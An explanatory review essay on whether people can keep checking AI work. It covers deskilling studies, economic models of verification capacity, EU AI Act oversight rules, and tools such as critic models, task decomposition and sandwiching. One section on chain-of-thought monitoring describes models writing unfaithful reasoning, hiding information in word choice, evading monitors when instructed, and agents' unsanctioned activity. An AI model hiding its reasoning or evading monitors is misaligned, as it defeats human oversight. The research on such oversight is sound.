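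This is good evidence that a person can learn a field's language without practising in the field, but weaker evidence that such a person can find an error, because the judges were trying to identify the physicist rather than find mistakes. Language models also write convincing tax law memoranda that can be wrong.

Still, people with interactional expertise may well know where errors tend to lie, which is the knowledge that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* most often lacked. Someone who had discussed trusts with tax lawyers for twenty years would probably ask where the beneficiaries live, even if they had never drafted a memorandum. Collins learned from people who did the physics, and this checker would likewise need to learn from tax lawyers who had done the work themselves.

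## How relying on AI reduces the skill needed to check it

Drafting memoranda is largely how tax lawyers learn where errors tend to occur, and the accounting firm now has an AI system to do the drafting. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over if something went wrong. Even experienced operators can lose their skills if they only watch, yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

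Bainbridge also expected the problem to grow. The people who supervised the first automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on what they had learned. Later operators would have only classroom instruction, which people don't understand or remember well unless they also practise.

Supervising is hard even for someone who still has the skill. According to Bainbridge, nobody can keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge whether a computer is doing the job well when the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

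Automation can weaken human checking in three ways: experienced people lose skills they no longer use, newcomers never acquire them, and employers stop paying for them. Experts who have lost skills may need only some practice, while newcomers need training from the beginning, and somebody has to pay for both.

### Experts who are out of practice

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the system was available on some days but not others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

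*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those patients, 39 more than they did.

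This was an observational study, so the doctors may not have missed those 39. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the season made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the doctors did perform worse, they may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

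Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

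| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' average rose, but the increase almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The three with the lowest rates at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average.

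The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help most hospitals, which will presumably keep using it as the Polish centres did.

The Norwegian study also can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Trainees normally improve with time, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

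Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, review several studies of pilots, who have relied on automation for much longer than people have relied on AI. In one, airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In another, 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

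These studies are also observational, but they are worrying for tax lawyers, whose skills are all cognitive. A long career may not protect a lawyer who has stopped drafting. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system did not use AI, so the problem isn't limited to AI.

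### Newcomers who never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI learn a new skill. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and then took a quiz without AI.

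The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, the skill a person needs to check a program written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned this skill because they made more errors and had to fix them.

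People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| What they did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
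| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The developers at the top of the table worked almost exactly like those who had the AI write everything, except that they also asked questions about the result. This suggests a trainee can use AI without learning less. But the groups are very small and the developers chose their own methods, so those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

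The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people remembered months later. No group had help from a human colleague, so the result doesn't show that asking an AI is worse for learning than asking a senior colleague. The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's summary of the study calls them "mostly junior". Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant, but they did not test this.

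*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People first solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last stage, and people asked more often when help cost them less. The researchers measured everyone's ability at the start, but people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more.

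Some evidence suggests that training with AI can instead improve skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With only six doctors, the difference could easily come from the individuals. An AI that points out a polyp may teach a trainee what polyps look like, as an instructor would, whereas a chatbot that provides a finished memorandum gives a trainee lawyer less reason to look for anything.

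An employer can't tell from AI-assisted work which trainees are learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people who practised between 2018 and 2025 on Codeforces, a programming website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. It matched them to the entrants in two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds having admitted people who use AI alongside their own practice and excluded people who use it instead of practising. A firm could likewise test its trainees under supervision and without AI.

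Nobody yet knows how much AI reduces learning across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people, but they show how people use skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people behind it

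Even an employer who understands all this may decide that human skill is no longer worth its cost. The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a mathematical model of that decision, in which an organisation has human reviewers and an automated checker that sometimes stops working. For example, the accounting firm might have a program that looks for errors in tax memoranda but can't be used for a while when the tax code changes. The model concerns the reviewers' verification capacity, their ability to detect a given kind of error without the program.

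Reviewers in the model wrongly reject 5% of sound work. They detect an error with probability

P(detect) = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645).

Here *K* is the reviewers' trained skill, *G* is the information the automated checker supplies, and 0.25 stands for what an untrained person could notice. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms. Skill and information are added inside the square root, so either can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows the effect of training that raises *K* from 1 to 2.

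| Automated checker | Errors detected with *K* = 1 | Errors detected with *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not working (*G* = 0) | 30% | 44% |
| Weak (*G* = 2.25) | 59% | 68% |
| Strong (*G* = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The same training adds 14 percentage points when the checker is down, about 9 with a weak checker, and only 0.2 with a strong one. An employer whose strong checker works most of the time therefore has little reason to pay for the training.

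Gan and Gan then simulate organisations that weigh the cost of practice and training against the full harm from missed errors. The next table shows each organisation after its checker has worked without interruption for a long time, and again after the checker fails.

| Automated checker | Skill kept (*K*) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
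| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers catch about one error in five. They start retraining at once and nearly catch up within ten periods, but miss many errors while retraining.

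This is still a sensible choice in the model, where the checker is down a fifth of the time. Over the long run, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of all errors, and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. While the checker is down, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. So a better tool can leave people less able to check, as in the pessimistic argument, even though fewer errors get through overall.

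The averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But a change in the tax code could stop the firm's program from working and also cause new errors in the memoranda, so the firm would be least able to catch errors when they were most common.

A firm may also have less reason to keep skilled people than the model assumes, because its clients bear part of the harm from bad advice. Gan and Gan calculate that if an organisation with the medium checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps so little skill that it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

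A manager might reply that the firm can retrain its people if the checker ever fails. Gan and Gan show with a separate example why this isn't enough. Suppose the work requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. The reviewers then have to get through four rounds of decisions, one now and one in each of the next three periods, with the skill they already have. If they start at 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have a skill of 1 left in the last of those rounds, they must start with

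1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372.

The firm therefore has to keep 37% more skill than the work requires on the day the checker fails. It could keep less if other trained people were due to arrive, if checking by hand during the failure kept people in practice, or if some decisions could wait until help came.

All these figures come from a model whose numbers Gan and Gan chose to illustrate their argument. Nobody has observed the detection rate fall to 21.5% in a real organisation. The model also assumes that people and the checker supply separate information, but if a tool works best when experts use it, improving the tool could make expertise more valuable. Gan and Gan propose an experiment in which teams receive a checking tool in random order and later take tests without it. The experiment would have to be large, because a single test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to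 reveal the loss of skill from one period to the next.

### Fewer junior posts

Christian Catalini's point that generating work has become much cheaper than verifying it is part of a larger economic theory. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms then have a reason to use work unchecked, such as a memorandum that takes minutes to write and three hours to check.

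The theory also explains how the number of people able to check AI could shrink. AI may take over the routine work that juniors would have learned from, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". They cite Matthew Beane's study of robotic surgery, in which trainees got so little practice that they had to learn essential skills unofficially. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which senior professionals turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them.

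The main evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists people. The decline doesn't show that these occupations will later lack good checkers. A smaller group of juniors might get better training, or might spend its time approving AI drafts.

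Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others. Suppose training a checker costs $200,000 more than the trainee's work brings in, and a trained checker is worth $300,000, after salary, to whichever firm employs them. If half of all trainees leave for a competitor, the firm spends $200,000 per trainee to gain $150,000 on average, so it doesn't train anyone. The profession would have gained $100,000 from each trainee. Firms have always faced this problem, but juniors' drafting used to pay for much of their training, and AI now does the drafting for far less.

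The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) expects genuine expertise to become more valuable. He argues in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that skilled people have to check AI systems' answers because the systems don't show how they reached them and still make things up. The checking becomes harder as AI produces more answers and uses up the easy problems. Schliesser leaves open whether the experts themselves will be paid for the extra value.

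Schliesser could be right even if Gan and Gan's model is right. A strong automated checker lowers the value of skill applied to each memorandum, but a firm that produces ten times as many memoranda may still need more tax lawyers. If it does, higher pay would draw more people into the profession, but they would take years to train, and somebody would have to give them work to learn on.

### Keeping people in practice

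One response would be to restrict AI to assisting people, so that they keep doing the work. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini doubts such limits would survive competition between firms. Catalini and colleagues instead propose artificial practice, in which AI generates exercises so that people can gain experience faster than on the job.

Practice of this type can work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that simulators and deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. The accounting firm could have its lawyers write memoranda on past trusts whose tax the authority has already settled, then compare their answers with the outcomes. It could also plant errors in sound memoranda and see who finds them.

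But an exercise can include only the faults its designer thought of. Bainbridge made this point about simulators for plant operators and concluded that training for emergencies should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, where possible.

Some regulators already require recent practice. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan describe, airline pilots may fly passengers or cargo only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies,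 on a simulator where necessary.

The reactor rules are the better model for checking because they include a test, whereas a count of takeoffs is a poor measure of the cognitive skills that pilots seem to lose more easily. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

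Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI: a minimum amount of checking without the automated aid, a regular test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. The test has to include sound cases as well as faulty ones, so that it also reveals who rejects good work.

Such rules cost money. If each tax lawyer wrote two memoranda a month without AI, at ten hours each, the practice would take 240 of the 1,800 hours in a working year, or 13%. A competitor that skipped it could charge less, which is an argument for applying the rule to every firm. Better tools can also make such rules more expensive. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a requirement to detect at least half of errors whenever the checker fails costs nothing extra with the weak or medium checker, because the organisation already keeps enough skill, but adds about 15% to the total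 cost with the strong one. Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983, writing that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

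These rules cover only some AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not private tax advice, so both articles probably don't apply to the accounting firm's memoranda. AI built into medical devices can also count as high-risk.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can step in only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. If they are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm, the organisation has only the illusion of human control.

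As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage while an automated part of the system is down. It has no equivalent of the reactor operators' quarterly shifts or annual test. A hospital could choose an overseer who has done 2,000 colonoscopies and never measure how many adenomas that doctor still finds without AI.

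Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, both articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

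## AI tools that help people check AI

A firm that is short of skilled checkers could give its existing staff AI tools to help them check. For example, trustees who doubt an AI's tax memorandum could read the reasoning the AI wrote before it answered, ask a second AI model to criticise the memorandum, or have an AI divide the question into smaller ones that a layman can answer. AISI lists as an open question whether people ignore such help or follow it uncritically. Recent experiments mostly suggest that they follow it too closely.

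### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The trustees might see the sentence "I will assume that all the beneficiaries live in the United States" there and know that it is false. The chain of thought can therefore reveal an error that isn't visible in the finished memorandum. It can't help if the model never considered where the beneficiaries live, and it may not record what determined the answer.

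Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added line such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Models that don't write out long reasoning do even worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts.

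Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can mislead:

1. The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it.
2. The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't describe that computation.
3. The model hides information in its choice or order of words, where an ordinary reader can't see it.

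Different problems with a model's written reasoning need different tests. Researchers can plant hints to reveal a justification written after the model reached its answer. They change or delete parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, which tests whether the words describe the computation. To look for hidden information, they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that readers could not see.

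Readers also can't easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small models before a given step, let them finish the solution 50 times, and counted how often they reached their original answer. They did the same after the step, and took the difference as the step's effect. In one geometry problem, a model wrote twice, in similar sentences, that it might have made an error. The first time changed nothing, but the second time the model found a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best possible score.

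An AI's reasoning can help people detect misconduct even when it is imperfect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several leading AI developers, describes monitoring this reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. OpenAI has said that a monitor of its agents' reasoning, had it been running, would probably have caught their unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

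The opportunity to check AI by reading its reasoning now looks more fragile. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models.

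The trustees are looking for errors of law, not misconduct, so they need to know whether reading an explanation helps a person reject a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on high school graduates. They randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam.

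| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reading the full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. For full reasoning, then, the figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. But people who read it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is discouraging. Showing arguments for and against did best, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

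Other studies have had mixed results on whether explanations do harm. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on AI answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no increase in over-reliance from explanations in a fact-checking experiment where participants had the evidence in front of them. They often used it to see through persuasive but misleading explanations. The results may differ because an explanation does less harm when readers can compare it with something else.

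### A second model as critic

A critic is a model that reads the memorandum and lists possible problems, each of which the trustees then check. They might never think of foreign residence themselves, but if the list includes "this does not consider whether any beneficiary lives abroad", they can find out in an afternoon.

Early results were promising. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that the summary's author had planted to mislead them. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these imaginary bugs than it did alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI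 Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out that the critic improved individual people's work, but that people and the critic together did not outperform the critic alone.

The models in those experiments are long out of date. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested eight newer models as critics on 237 AI-written solutions to very difficult physics questions. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Each model read every solution and reported whether it contained an error and, if so, where. A model's score was the average of the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed, so guessing would score 50%.

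The critics averaged 63.7% when they saw only the question and the solution, and 79.6% when they also had the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of solutions with wrong final answers that they flagged by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 solutions with correct final answers. The critics seem mostly to have compared the conclusion with the answer key rather than become better at checking reasoning.

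Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the critics a false answer key. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the critics flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged was 58 points higher, and the critics usually identified a valid step in the middle as the error.

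The labels for the 24 difficult cases are less certain than the rest, because physicists and a separate AI review often disagreed about where an error was, and the lead author settled the label in 16 of them. The main finding doesn't depend on these cases, and it matters to the trustees, who have no answer key. For them, the lower score is a better guide to how much a critic could help. They should also avoid telling a critic that the memorandum has already passed review, since the critic may treat that as evidence that the memorandum is correct.

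Critics have similar trouble with research plans. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that were identical except for a flaw planted in one of them. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. Critics would probably do worse on real proposals, which don't come with an unflawed version for comparison.

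### A task divided into smaller questions

A layman can't judge whether six pages of tax advice are right, but can say where each beneficiary lived and who received the March payment. An AI could ask for such facts and combine them. Shi and colleagues tested a version of this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

1. The model states the goal and divides the task into smaller questions.
2. It answers each small question several times. Its confidence is the share of those answers that agree.
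3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, and the person can change them.
4. The person answers the remaining questions.
5. The model divides any unresolved question again, or combines the answers into a conclusion for the person to review.

In practice, the model often left people little to do. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the small answers, and in 86.5% of sessions the person had nothing left to answer.

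Some of the small questions also steered people. In one item, raters had to choose which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. All three people who worked without help chose correctly. Three others saw small questions, such as which reply showed more empathy, each with the model's preference already filled in, and all three chose wrongly. In another item, three people had to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years. Each started from a different fact that the model had filled in, and each named a different wrong director. The model's final answer, which they did not see, was right.

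Splitting a question into smaller ones can even lose the original question. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which smaller questions helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions were about the subject of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. The same could happen with the tax memorandum. If the AI that overlooked the rule on foreign beneficiaries also writes the smaller questions, it may well not ask where anyone lives. A list of questions from a tax lawyer would be safer.

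### Testing help on people without the expertise

To find out whether any of these tools works, researchers need people who can't check the answer themselves and another way to know the answer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a design for this in 2021 that became known as sandwiching. The name refers to the model's place between non-experts, who know less than it does, and experts, who know more. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experts only score the results at the end. A method that works here might also work later, when a model knows more than every expert and nobody can score its answers.

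In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of the design. People who discussed hard multiple-choice questions with an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people working without it. This looked like evidence that non-experts can question a model and discover when it is wrong.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions with four options each, and guesses the others. Alone, this person gets about 47 right. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time, both on those 30 questions and on the rest, gets 49 of the other 70. By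 trusting it on those 70, the person scores 79 without evaluating any arguments. If a better chatbot also knows the answers to the first 30, the person adds nothing to its score.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects in which most people have no knowledge to add: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Everyone knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It was right on three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from about 55% before the discussion to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot.

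Half of the participants first read the model's argument for each of the two answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the chatbot had earlier given the wrong one. In 40 of these, people had caught the chatbot contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the chatbot had simply changed its answer. Catching contradictions will work less well on a model that gives wrong answers without contradicting itself.

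In the second, much more thorough experiment, 106 paid freelancers each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, which again was right three times out of four, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. These participants got 73% right and the others 74%. Domain experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help. Ten more people, who used web searches without any AI, also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

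After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This also happened in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a person confirms can make the conclusion seem more likely.

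Confirmation bias can therefore strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. Even a careful trustee may check 20 citations, find them all genuine, and become more confident in a memorandum that misses the exception. Recchia and colleagues warn that this could happen even to a checker who hasn't seen the model's answer, if the checker can guess it.

These experiments used old models and questions with only two possible answers, so they don't show that better tools would fail. Their results suggest comparing any tool with simply accepting the model's answer. Many studies leave out this comparison by having the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time.

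### When people and models make different mistakes

Helping people agree with a good model is of little use, because one could use the model's answer directly. A human checker adds something only by being right when the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. People judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe order, and which of several facts about a culture is true. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. Each group's answer was the majority or most common answer among its three members.

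Groups without help got 62.5% of the items right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. The study defines two measures for comparing them:

- The opportunity is the share of items on which the people are right and the model is wrong.
- The risk is the share on which the people are wrong and the model is right.

The second column of the table applies these measures to 100 typical items. The third column, derived from the accuracy figures Shi and colleagues report, shows what happened when Sonnet gave people its three best answers, each with a short reason.

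| Out of 100 items | People without help | People with three suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only the model right (risk) | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |

The model got 65.3 items right, and the people got another 12.7 right that the model missed, so someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the people would get 78.0 right. Always believing the people would give 62.5, because it would mean missing the 15.5 that only the model got right.

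With the suggested answers, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy gained 4.8 percentage points from items Sonnet got right and lost 5.6 from items it got wrong, and that loss lowered the best possible combined score from 78.0% to 72.4%. Dividing the task into smaller questions raised overall accuracy slightly, to 64.5%, but also lowered accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

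The suggestions came in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage people from copying its top choice, but this didn't work well. On the deception items, when the model's top choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these items, a trading program had bought shares after insider tips, and its report to its manager disclosed the tips. All three people without help correctly judged the report not deceptive. The model's top choice was "deceptive", and all three people who saw its suggestions agreed, though with less confidence than the first three, so they seem to have deferred to the model despite having doubts.

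Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies, with different people for each condition within a dataset, and can't show that assignment was random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. On two datasets, the models giving help couldn't search the web, while the models in the comparison could. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the fall was similar with two kinds of help, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The study also left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more, so the 12.7% is not a general figure. On easier work, people would have fewer of the model's errors to correct.

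To benefit from combining people's answers with a model's, one must know when to believe the people. Shi and colleagues tried rules based on how confident the people and the model were, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the people or the model alone, whichever was better. This is partly because a model can be consistently wrong. On unsafe orders to the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right, so picking the more consistent source meant using Sonnet's wrong answer on all 39.

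Using a second model instead of people to check the first would be cheaper, but the second model shares more of the first model's errors. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between people and either model. In Shi and colleagues' results on 3,163 test items, Sonnet got 33 out of every 100 wrong. Gemini was also wrong on 25 of those 33, compared with about 12 if its errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's. People were wrong on 21. So Gemini could have corrected 8 of the 33 errors and people 12, although people were no more accurate than Gemini overall. A firm that uses one model to check another's memoranda should expect the second model to miss many of the same exceptions.

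### When help did work

In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help improved people's accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness drawn from legislation and medical sources. The models were good at these questions, which people answered poorly without help. On the test items, people given suggestions from Sonnet got 69% right, but Sonnet alone got 84.5%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

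AI help has also improved checking outside the laboratory. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) describes a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which an AI gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Their comments became more specific and easier for authors to act on. The reviewers already knew the field and had formed their own opinion of the paper, so the AI had less chance to replace their judgement. The experiment measured the quality of the comments, not whether reviewers found more errors.

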